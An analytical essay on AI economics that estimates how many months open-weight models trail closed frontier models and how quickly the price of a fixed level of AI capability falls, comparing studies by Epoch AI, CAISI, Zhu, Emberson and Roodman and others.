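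Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats near-ties. For every day in the period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits, so it could count as matching a closed model that was probably better. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

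The treatment of ties thus explains two of the three missing months. The third is well within the error. The 90% interval for the average gap ran from 7 to 11 points, or six to just over nine months at 14 points a year, and the frontier's rate of progress also varies from one half-year to the next. At the same rate, two months are worth 2.3 points, so Epoch AI's rule let an open model count as having caught up with closed models that scored, on average, about that much higher.

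Some tolerance is reasonable because a score difference too small to measure can change the lag by more than three months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, scored 149.94, and GPT-5 scored 150.00. A strict look-back from GLM-5.1 stops at GPT-5, which gives a lag of 243 days. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.3 points higher, it would have passed both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, the look-back would have stopped at Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been 140 days. Nobody can measure a model to within 0.3 points, and GLM-5.1's own interval was almost ten points wide.

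The 5% rule always resolves uncertainty in the follower's favour, so noisier scores make open models look closer. We could just as easily count a follower as having caught up only when it won in 95% of the refits, and the average lag would then be longer than six months. Six months is the better central estimate from these data, while four months is closer to a lower limit, the shortest lag that the scores don't clearly rule out.

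In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI likewise counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4, about 14 months after GPT-4's release, though DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The headline lag was three months. The detailed calculation gave 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a score gap of seven points (interval 0 to 14). The rise from three months in the October report to four in the May report is much smaller than this uncertainty. The two reports also averaged differently, over capability levels in October and over days in May.

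Epoch AI used a simpler tolerance when it compared China with the United States, treating any two models within one point of each other as equal. But one point doesn't always represent the same amount of time. It corresponded to two months before September 2024, when the frontier was rising by six points a year, and to less than one month afterwards.

### The main estimates

The table lists the main overall estimates by the date to which they apply.

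| Source and date | Follower | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since January 2023 | Threshold crossing at all levels; near-ties count as caught up | 3 months (3.5 before rounding) |
| Epoch AI, about the end of 2025 | Best Chinese models since 2023 | Daily look-back; scores within one point count as equal | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closest American model, with trend lines | About 8 months |
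| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Daily look-back; near-ties count as caught up | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Closest American model, with trend lines | About 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Strict look-back | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Much of the difference between the four-month and eight-month lag estimates of May 2026 comes from which follower was measured and how ties were treated. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old. Epoch AI had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, but in the summer it gave the model 149.2, just under GPT-5's 150. Unless an older model's score had risen in the meantime, a strict look-back on Epoch AI's own index would also match DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5 and give a lag of about eight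 and a half months. Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored just above GPT-5 and so had a lag of five months.

The tests mattered more for GLM-5.2. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, while yaroslavvb matched it to GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The two lags differ by 84 days, the time between those two OpenAI releases. In Epoch AI's table, the two OpenAI models are only 2.4 points apart, and their intervals overlap by about three-quarters of their width. When a company releases improved models every three months, a modest disagreement about a follower's score can shift the estimated lag by three months.

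Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows the effect of both the scale and the tolerance. Raschka, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, put it 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. A strict look-back on Epoch AI's May table gives 33 days, the time since the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored one point higher. Epoch AI treated that difference as a tie in its October report, so by its count the gap closed when Llama 3.1 405B came out and reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

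The estimates for Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, have a similar spread. Raschka's look-back gives 95 days at release. Judging by the release materials, Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* put the new gap at perhaps three to five months, down from "the debated 6-9 months". The longest estimate is a guess of about six months in thezvi's review.

Most of these figures may understate the true lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed laboratories may keep their best models unreleased. The lag in a single field can also differ from the overall lag. In hacking, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months that summer, as Import AI (2026) reported.

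### Why the lag grows every day

Because a look-back lag keeps growing until a better follower comes out, and then usually drops, a chart of it looks like the teeth of a saw. Here is the strict lag of the best open-weight model in the first months of 2026, from the scores in Epoch AI's table:

| Date | Best open-weight model | Strict lag |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5, on release | 173 days |
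| 6 April | Kimi K2.5 | 242 days |
| 7 April | GLM-5.1, on release | 243 days |
| 19 April | GLM-5.1 | 255 days |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6, on release | 153 days |
| 28 May | Kimi K2.6 | 191 days |

GLM-5.1 was better than Kimi K2.5 but did not change the lag, because it also fell just short of GPT-5. The release of Kimi K2.6 then cut the lag by more than three months.

The lag is shortest on the day a follower releases a better model and grows until the next release, so a release-day lag will nearly always be shorter than an average over time. If followers release a better model every 60 days and each is 90 days behind on release, the lag grows from 90 to 150 days between releases and averages 120. Raschka's 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a release-day figure, while Epoch AI's four months is an average over every day in the period, so comparing the two would overstate how much open models gained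 between May and November. Raschka's figure of 93 days for 3 December is a fairer comparison, though it describes a single day and comes from a different scale.

The release-day lag is the better measure of a laboratory's progress, because the laboratory can't improve a model it has already published. The average lag is more useful for knowing what the public could download on an ordinary day.

### Looking forward

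Every lag in the table of main estimates is backward-looking, but a government that has just learned of a dangerous capability in a new closed model wants to know how long it will be before anyone can download a model with the same capability.

The two views can give the same measurement different dates. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 reached it in April 2026. Looking backward, we would say that the lag in April 2026 was 8.4 months, and looking forward, that the lead GPT-5 opened up in August 2025 lasted 8.4 months. On a chart of lags over time, the point would appear eight months later under the backward-looking view.

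Forward-looking charts understate recent lags because some leads haven't ended yet. By 28 May 2026, no open-weight model had matched Gemini 3 Pro or any of the five closed models that set records after it. Those leads had lasted between one and six months so far. If we leave them out, the only recent leads on the chart are the ones that ended quickly, and followers seem to be catching up faster than before. If we count them as finished, we record each lead as shorter than it will turn out to be.

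Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. Their standard solution is survival analysis, which records an unfinished case as "at least this long" so that it still contributes to the estimate. The last row in the table of levels above would count as at least 3.7 months. Backward-looking lags avoid the problem because each one ends with a follower that already exists.

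We can only forecast how long open models will take to match today's frontier. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out, it scored 7.8 points above Kimi K2.6. The best open score rose by 13.4 points a year between DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. At that pace, an open model would match GPT-5.5 Pro in mid-November 2026. If we start from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, the rate is 9.4 points a year and the forecast moves to February 2027.

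Both dates were probably too late. Kimi K3's weights were still unreleased on 20 July, and they came out before those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Raschka put Kimi K3 95 days behind on release, so the closed model it matched came out no earlier than mid-April, shortly before the GPT-5.5 models appeared. This isn't an exact test, because the scale is different, but one unusually strong release was enough to beat a forecast based on more than a year of data.

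### The luck of the first to cross

All three methods depend on record-setters, and a model can set a record partly by luck. Suppose that five models each have a true ability of 149, and that their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of two points. Each model has a 31% chance of scoring above 150, and the chance that at least one does is 84%. A group of models will therefore often appear to reach 150 before any of them has a true ability that high.

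If this happened equally to closed and open models, it would move both dates and mostly cancel out. But testers tend to run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early and makes the measured lag too long. Trend lines have the same weakness, because a line through record-setters sits a little above the models' actual abilities. The one-sided rule for ties has the opposite effect, making the lag too short, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

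## How fast the price of a given capability falls

A follower model that matches an older frontier model is often cheaper, but the size of the discount is even harder to measure than the lag in months. Estimates of the yearly fall in the price of a fixed level of AI capability range from about 30% to a factor of 900, mostly because researchers make different choices about which prices to count and what to hold constant. Economists faced the same choices decades ago when they tried to measure the price of computers.

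### Following products or pricing quality

Statistical offices usually measure price changes with a *matched-model index*, which averages the month-to-month price changes of individual products and leaves out a new product until it has two months of prices. The method needs no measure of quality because it compares each product only with itself. It can pick up progress indirectly if sellers cut the prices of old products whenever a better one appears. But if they keep old prices unchanged and release a better product at the same price, the index doesn't change.

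Zhu recounts that Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found in 2018 that the official producer price index understated the fall in microprocessor prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of chips already on sale. They measured chip quality with benchmark scores and used a *hedonic index*, which estimates the price change at constant quality from a regression of price on quality. Berndt and Griliches had taken a similar approach to microcomputers in 1993, measuring quality by characteristics such as clock speed, memory and hard-disk storage. For example, if doubling the memory normally adds 20% to the price, a new machine with twice the memory at last year's price is about 17% cheaper at constant quality.

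Such a regression estimates what the market charges for a little more quality. Rosen explained in 1974 that when a product comes in many varieties, buyers and sellers together determine how its price varies with quality. The price of an improvement needn't equal the cost of making it or the most that any particular buyer would pay for it. Zhu warns that AI prices may be especially far from cost because some sellers subsidise them or set them for strategic reasons.

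Pakes showed in 2003 that a hedonic index sets an upper limit on the change in the cost of living. If the index falls by 40%, a buyer can get the same capability as before for 40% less, and one who picks a better model instead presumably prefers it. The cost of being as well off as before has therefore fallen by at least 40%, but the index doesn't measure how much further it fell.

The choice of method matters because governments use price indices to separate real growth from inflation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses matched models, with no hedonic adjustment, for software in the consumer price index. In 2026 Makridis and Brynjolfsson proposed experimental measures that would use AI benchmark scores to adjust software prices.

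### Three models and two months

The regression behind a hedonic index for AI models is

log p = α + βθ + δₜ

Here p is a model's price in month t, θ is its capability score and α is a constant. β is the *price gradient*, the rise in the log of price per unit of capability. The month effect, δₜ, is the difference in log price between month t and the first month, which is the same at every level of capability. The index is exp(δₜ).

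Suppose two models are on sale in the first month. In the second month, their prices stay the same, and a new model that is better than both goes on sale at the price of the better of the two.

| Model | Capability | Price in month 1 | Price in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $4 | $4 |
| B | 2 | $8 | $8 |
| C | 3 | Not on sale | $8 |

A matched-model index compares A and B only with themselves, and shows no change. The average log price rises from 1.733 to 1.848, a price increase of about 12%, because the new model costs more than A.

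We need β to find the price change at constant capability. In month 1, one more unit of capability doubles the price, so the slope is log 2, or 0.693. In month 2, the best-fit line for the three models is half as steep. The regression combines both months into a single β of 0.416, which is closer to the second month's slope because that month has more models over a wider range of capability.

The fitted line passes through the average price and average capability of each month, so the change in the month effect splits exactly into two parts:

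δ₂ − δ₁ = (change in average log price) − β × (change in average capability)

The first part, the *price term*, is +0.116. The second part, the *quality term*, is −0.416 × 0.5 = −0.208, because average capability rises from 1.5 to 2. The total is −0.092, so the hedonic index falls by about 9%.

This result depends heavily on β. If the gradient were half as large, the quality term would be only −0.104 and the index would rise by about 1%.

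A simpler method tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of capability. It shows no fall in this example either, because the cheapest model with a capability of at least 2 costs $8 in both months, and a capability of 3 has no month 1 price to compare with. If C had entered at $6, the price of reaching 2 would have fallen by 25%, while the matched-model index would still have shown no change.

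### An index from archived prices

Zhu applied the regression to models sold through APIs. Past prices came from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages, including many found only in the pages' underlying data, not in any visible table. The panel has 21,024 monthly prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, starting in February 2024. Only 500 of these models have a capability estimate, and the main comparisons use 496. Zhu checked 40 prices by hand against their sources and found no errors, but none of the 40 came from the archive.

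The main index uses rolling windows of 13 months. Zhu ran the regression on the first 13 months and kept only the change in the index between the last two months. Zhu then repeated this, moving the window forward one month at a time, and joined the changes to form the full index. A single regression over the whole period would have held β constant, but β fell. A model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 2.2 times as much in the first window and about 1.6 times as much in the last.

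Between January 2025 and July 2026, the main index fell by 0.51 a year in logs (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40% a year (10% to 59%). The matched-model indices fell by 0.07, or 7%. By this estimate, a statistician who followed only existing models would have missed 86% of the log decline.

The price term was slightly positive, because the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. All of the decline came from the quality term, which was −0.58 a year. Over the 18 months, the average model on sale became 1.46 standard deviations more capable while its price hardly changed.

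Since β multiplies the whole gain in capability, errors in the capability scores matter as they did in the toy example. Random error in θ spreads the models sideways on the chart and flattens the line through them. Zhu's main version draws twenty plausible scores for each model, which adds random error and cuts the gradient to about 61% of what the best single estimates give. A second version treats those single estimates as exact. A third, regression calibration, pulls uncertain scores towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month. Zhu also repeated all three without six anchor benchmarks that may have leaked into training data.

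| Yearly fall in logs, January 2025 to July 2026 | All ten anchors | Without six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible scores (main version) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Single best estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The central estimates of the price decline range from 0.34 to 0.89, or 29% to 59% a year. All are well above the matched-model rate of 0.07, so the direction of the correction seems reliable. The size of the correction seems uncertain because Zhu cannot tell which treatment is right, and two of the six intervals include zero.

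### A few releases made most of the difference

Half of the index's total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, and another 14% came in May 2025. In each of these months, models already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.002 in logs, and newly added models accounted for the rest of the change. These included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February, the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 in May, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5 in September. (A model enters the index when the archive first shows its price, which can be a month after its release.) GPT-5 nano alone accounted for 43% of September's fall, and the fall disappeared when Zhu refitted the index without that month's new releases.

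Most of the models on this list are small, cheap versions that a frontier company sold alongside its larger models. The price of a given capability therefore fell mostly when a company released a cheap follower, often to its own frontier model.

Because the index depends on a handful of releases, its measured rate of decline is also sensitive to the start and end dates. Starting in February 2025 instead of January lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43. The entire decline took place in 2025, when the index fell by 0.81 in eleven months, to less than half its starting level. From January to July 2026 it rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. The decline may have continued, since the bottom of that interval is equivalent to a fall of about 0.33 over a year. But even that is slower than 0.51, so the last seven months don't support projecting the 0.51 rate into the future.

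Including one more month, August 2026, would have changed the result a great deal. The first version of Zhu's paper included it and reported a fall of 0.73 a year. August was the only month with prices taken from live pages, and the change of source replaced nearly the whole sample. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Among the 203 models with a price in both months, the median change was zero. The apparent price drop in August therefore came mostly from the change of source, and the second version of the paper ends in July.

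Zhu made that decision after seeing the August result, and it broke a rule set beforehand that would have kept the month. Researchers usually set such rules to avoid choosing the answer they prefer. This change is easier to accept than most because it made the headline figure smaller and the evidence for it is strong.

The estimated decline is slower and less certain over longer periods. With seven-month windows, the index can start in July 2024, and it falls by 0.31 a year. A single regression from February 2024 gives a fall of 0.26 a year. The intervals for both estimates include zero. Over these longer periods, the matched-model index falls by 0.14 to 0.15 a year, twice as fast as in the main window.

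Zhu's sample covers only text and code, and it counts every listing equally, regardless of how many people use it. (When Zhu weighted a small subset by usage, the decline was steeper.) A 2025 OECD study by André and colleagues partly addressed both limits by building quality-adjusted price indicators for several kinds of AI model and combining them using assumed levels of demand. The combined price fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, which is 0.88 a year in logs. That is near the top of Zhu's range, but the agreement could be a coincidence, because the two periods don't overlap and the OECD figure covers other products.

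*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) uses a cruder method, grouping models by market tier. Token prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, equal to log declines of 0.63 and 0.45 a year. A tier isn't a fixed level of capability, because the models in it improve. Even so, these rates are close to Zhu's and far from the ones that get the most attention.

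### The cheapest model that passes a test

The best-known rates come from studies that set a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. In 2024, Appenzeller estimated that this price fell about tenfold a year. In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks, using several scores on each. For each score, they took the models that reached it, in order of release, and kept each one that was cheaper than all the earlier ones. They then fitted a straight line to the log prices by date. Prices fell by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

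Their series for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, shows how this works:

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
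| 13 December 2024 | Phi-4 | $0.12 |

The price fell 312-fold in 21 months. Epoch AI's fitted line gives a 40-fold fall per year, while a line drawn from the first price to the last gives about 26-fold. Neither rate shows how uneven the fall was. The price dropped by a factor of 115 between November 2023 and May 2024, then by one cent over the next seven months.

The series also depends on a tie between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4, which both scored 33%. If Claude 3 Haiku had scored one point lower, the price would have stayed at $6 until the middle of April. When Epoch AI compared 33 of its GPQA Diamond results with those of Artificial Analysis, they differed by 2.9 points on average, so a one-point difference is well within the noise. GPT-4's 33% is also an assumption, because nobody had tested the original GPT-4 on these questions and Epoch AI used the score of a slightly later version.

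As with lags, a model can cross the threshold by luck, and the method then treats its low price as the price of that capability. The method also keeps only new lows, so the recorded price never rises, even if a seller withdraws a low-priced offer or raises its price.

Many of the trends are also short. The series for GPT-4o's score on the same benchmark has four prices over seven months, during which the lowest price fell from $7.50 to $0.12. Turning that into a yearly rate means assuming the fall would have continued for another five months. Cottier and colleagues noted that the fastest trends were all recent and might not last. When they dropped data from before January 2024, the median price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year.

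### Paying by the token or by the task

Cottier and colleagues excluded reasoning models because the amount of text these models generate makes comparisons of price per token misleading. Nearly all leading models are now reasoning models, so the difference between price per token and price per finished task matters for most comparisons.

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with what they actually cost to use on twelve kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more to use, so it must have used about seven times as much billable text for the same work. Even when the same model answered the same question again, the length of its reasoning varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

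A price per task is closer to what a buyer cares about than a price per token, but it needs token counts as well as prices. Zhu had only one set of counts, which Artificial Analysis made in July or August 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. Of the three resulting versions of the index, one rose by 0.31 a year in logs, one rose by 0.79 and one fell by 0.48, and every interval included zero. The first version of Zhu's paper reported a result for the price per task, but the second withdraws it. These data don't show whether the quality-adjusted price of a finished task rose or fell.

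In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied each model's token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs by archived prices to get the cost of running a whole benchmark from April 2024 to November 2025. They then regressed the log of that cost on the model's score and the date. This is close to a hedonic regression, with a steady yearly trend in place of separate month effects. They ran it mainly on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

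The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. It fell somewhat more slowly for models that anyone can host, where competition leaves less room for profit. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a roughly threefold fall per year to better algorithms.

Over the same period, the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models are larger and reason for longer, so reaching the best score keeps getting more expensive, even as matching any older score gets cheaper. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of o3 on ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the progress over time coincided with higher spending per run.

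Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, produced the most thorough estimate of this kind so far. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, across models, reasoning settings and token limits. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives an example from GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model. The summary calls this model o3, but the one released then was o3-mini. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. This was far faster than the average rate of 13-fold a year, which would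 have reduced the cost by a factor of about 45 over the same period.

The decline also slows with time after models first reach the score. Roodman and Bye report that the cost falls by 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that a company can charge a premium while it alone offers a capability, and that competition then removes the premium.

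Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, takes these results as evidence that open models threaten the frontier companies less than they seem to, because those companies keep lowering the cost of each capability level themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna fits this view. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of reaching different scores on GPQA Diamond in November 2025, the cheapest option was usually an open-weight model at low and moderate scores, and closed models led mainly at the highest scores.

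### Why the rates are so far apart

The studies are easier to compare when all their rates are in the same form. A 13-fold annual fall means the price ends the year at a thirteenth of its starting level.

| Study | Price of | Models it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | A token | Each existing listing | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | A token | All benchmarked models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.4 to 2.4 across versions) |
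| OECD | Several kinds of AI service | Whole market, with assumed demand | March 2023 to January 2025 | 2.4-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run | Best bargains | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | A benchmark question | Cheapest route to a score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI | A token | Cheapest at a score, without reasoning models | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold (median 50) |

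Some studies follow only the cheapest models and others the whole market. This difference may double the measured rate of decline, but it can't explain why one estimate is 1.7-fold a year and another is 13-fold. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability. This price fell 1.6-fold a year for models above the median capability of January 2025, about the same as the main index, and 2.3-fold for models above the 75th percentile. When Gundlach and colleagues ran their regression on all models rather than only the best bargains, the declines shrank by almost half.

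The level of capability makes a larger difference. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The highest scores are also the newest, so this matches the pattern that Roodman and Bye describe, in which prices fall steeply at first and more slowly later. A study that starts each series on the day a frontier model first reaches a score begins with the highest price for that score. Zhu instead used thresholds that a half or a quarter of the models on sale in January 2025 had already passed. Zhu's 2.3-fold is therefore probably better compared with the 4.7-fold that Roodman and Bye give for older capabilities, which removes most of the disagreement.

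Part of the remaining difference between the estimates may come from whether they measure price per token or per task. Measuring per task can make the estimated decline slower or faster. When new models reason at length, the cost of a task falls more slowly than the price of a token, and Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their rates are lower than Cottier's. But a later model may also match an old score on a low reasoning setting, using very few tokens. Its list price per token is the same on every setting, so a per-token index misses this saving. Emberson and Roodman's method captures it because it searches over the settings.

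Measuring price per token instead of the cost of running the benchmark seems to have made little difference before reasoning models spread. Cottier and colleagues rechecked six of their trends using the benchmark cost, and in the trend that changed most, the price fell 200-fold a year instead of 400-fold.

The estimated rate depends on the period because prices fell so unevenly. The GPT-4 series above covers the collapse of early 2024, while Zhu's main window misses it and Gundlach and colleagues cover only its end. The rate also varies by benchmark. Emberson and Roodman found that prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol and colleagues, 2025) estimated the average cost of getting one correct answer, and its results varied even within mathematics. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it found that costs fell 24.5-fold a year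 on a set of general competition problems and 3.2-fold on a harder set.

The right rate depends on the purpose. A statistical office adjusting total AI spending for inflation needs an index of the whole market. The threshold studies would greatly overstate the fall in that index, because most customers don't switch to the cheapest adequate model every few months. A company that uses AI for one fixed job, and has engineers who can switch models whenever a cheaper one passes its tests, might see its prices fall at closer to the threshold rates.

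For a follower six months behind the frontier, a six-month-old capability would cost 77% of its original price at Zhu's main rate, 28% at Emberson and Roodman's average rate, and 12% at their rate for new capabilities. The 12% figure fits this situation best because a six-month-old capability is still new. However, it applies only to the cheapest model that reaches the frontier's old score, and a follower can match that score and still charge several times as much.

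## What a capability lead is worth in money

A hedonic regression can put a price on a capability lead. It uses the score gap between a frontier model and a follower to predict how much more the frontier model should cost today, and how long a buyer would have to wait to get the same capability at the follower's price.

### From a score gap to a premium and a delay

In Zhu's regression, log price rises by the price gradient, β, for each unit of capability. Two models on sale in the same month share a month effect, which cancels when we compare them. If the frontier model is g units ahead, then

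frontier price / follower price = exp(βg)

The delay comes from the same line. Suppose the price of a fixed capability falls by r a year in logs. Frontier capability starts out βg above the follower's price, also in logs, so it reaches that price once it has fallen by βg:

delay in years = βg / r

To illustrate, we assume a gap of half a standard deviation on Zhu's scale. The gradients in this table come from Zhu's last 13-month window, and the yearly declines cover January 2025 to July 2026.

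| Version of Zhu's estimates | Gradient (β) | Yearly fall in logs (r) | Premium | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimates, all ten anchors | 0.63 | 0.89 | 37% | 4 months |
| Plausible scores, all ten anchors | 0.44 | 0.51 | 25% | 5 months |
| Single best estimates, without six suspect anchors | 0.49 | 0.38 | 28% | 8 months |

In the middle row, if a follower model costs $2.00 per million tokens, the frontier model should cost about $2.49. About five months later, a model as good as that frontier model should sell for $2.00.

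The gap of half a standard deviation is an assumption, not a measured difference between two particular models. It equals about six months of ordinary progress, because the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations over those 18 months.

That figure also explains most of the delay. Because the quality-adjusted decline came almost entirely from rising capability, r is roughly the gradient multiplied by v, the yearly gain in average capability. If r = βv, the gradient cancels:

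βg / r = g / v

Since v was close to one standard deviation a year, a lead of half a standard deviation is equivalent to a delay of about six months, whatever the gradient is. The delays in the table vary more because they combine the last window's gradient with the whole period's decline, and the gradient changed over that period. With the median gradient across all windows, the delays in the three rows are 6.7, 6.6 and 7.6 months. The delay is another lag in months, based on the progress of the average model on sale, and it adds little independent evidence about how far behind followers are.

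The delay may also have been longer in 2026. Zhu's main index was roughly flat from January to July, and if constant-quality prices stop falling, the price of frontier capability never falls to the follower's. Even the fastest decline within the interval for those months, about 0.33 a year, would give a delay of eight months with the gradient of 0.44. Over the full 18 months, the interval for the main rate of decline gives a delay of anywhere from three months to two years.

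The premium depends on the gradient, and Zhu's estimates differ on whether the gradient has risen or fallen. With all ten anchors and single best estimates, a lead of half a standard deviation added 86% to the price in the first window, which ended in February 2025, and 37% in the last. Without the suspect anchors, the premium rose from 14% to 28%. We therefore can't tell from these data whether a lead of a given size has become cheaper or more expensive.

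### What buyers pay for closed models

No published study seems to directly price the gap between frontier models and followers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) comes close, but it measures revenue shares. It estimates that the typical frontier model loses half its share of market revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. A developer's lead in capability shrinks much more slowly, by 39% to 50% a year (0.5 to 0.7 in logs), because the developer carries what it has learned into its next model.

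Evidence on prices comes mostly from OpenRouter. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) regressed the log price of input tokens on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for 152 models. Each additional point was associated with a 3.9% higher price, but the index alone explained only a tenth of the variation in log prices. At nearly any score, the most expensive models cost up to a hundred times as much as the cheapest.

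Whether a model was open or closed mattered far more. At the same index score, open models cost 87% less. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the discount at about 90% in a 2026 article with the same main title.

Capability alone can't explain a price ratio that large. At Zhu's last-window gradients of 0.44 to 0.63, a model would need a lead of 3.2 to 4.5 standard deviations to be seven times as expensive as another, which is more than three years of average progress. The lags estimated from scores are only months, and the models Demirer and colleagues compared had equal scores.

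Price tracks quality more closely in some comparisons. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 20 models and found a correlation of 0.69 between their scores and the log of their output price, enough to account for nearly half the variation. Some cheaper models still outscored more expensive ones. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.340 at $0.42 per million output tokens, while GPT-5 Mini scored 0.311 at $2.00.

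Near the top of the market, the best open model in Mozilla's September 2026 comparison scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price, so the leader cost 67% more. At 3.9% a point, three points would be worth about 12%, though this is only a rough check because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in the meantime. Mozilla also found an open model two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its price. If it was the same open model, Fable 5 cost twice as much as a closed model that scored one point higher.

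### Why buyers pay it

Some buyers pay more for a model that scores lower. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter usage from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, earned 96% of the revenue, and cost about six times as much as open models on average. Weighted by usage, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a science benchmark.

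Many popular closed models had a better and cheaper open alternative. Qwen3 235B beat GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 75% to 67%, and on a coding benchmark, 52% to 46%. It cost $0.18 per million input tokens, while GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 and was used orders of magnitude more. Nagle and Yue calculated that if every customer using such a closed model had switched to a better open one, average prices would have fallen by about 70% and benchmark scores would have risen by 14%. Extrapolating to the whole market gives an estimated saving of $24.8 billion for 2025. That figure is very rough, since it relies on data from OpenRouter, which carries only about 1% of the market, and customers could have made part of the saving by switching to a newer closed model.

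Nagle and Yue list possible reasons but can't tell how much each one matters. Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter in use, such as safety and style. Companies have tuned their prompts and software to one model's habits and would have to redo that work to switch. A large supplier can be held liable when something goes wrong, but a small host may not be. Other buyers haven't noticed the newer models, or believe that a Chinese model sends their data to China even when an American company runs it on its own computers.

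Customers' responses to prices suggest that they see different models as poor substitutes. Demirer and colleagues used day-to-day price differences between hosts of the same model to estimate that a 10% price cut brings a host slightly more than 10% extra use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The second figure doesn't isolate the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers, but the difference between the two figures is large. Demirer and colleagues also found that most firms using several models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service sent over 90% of their requests to just one.

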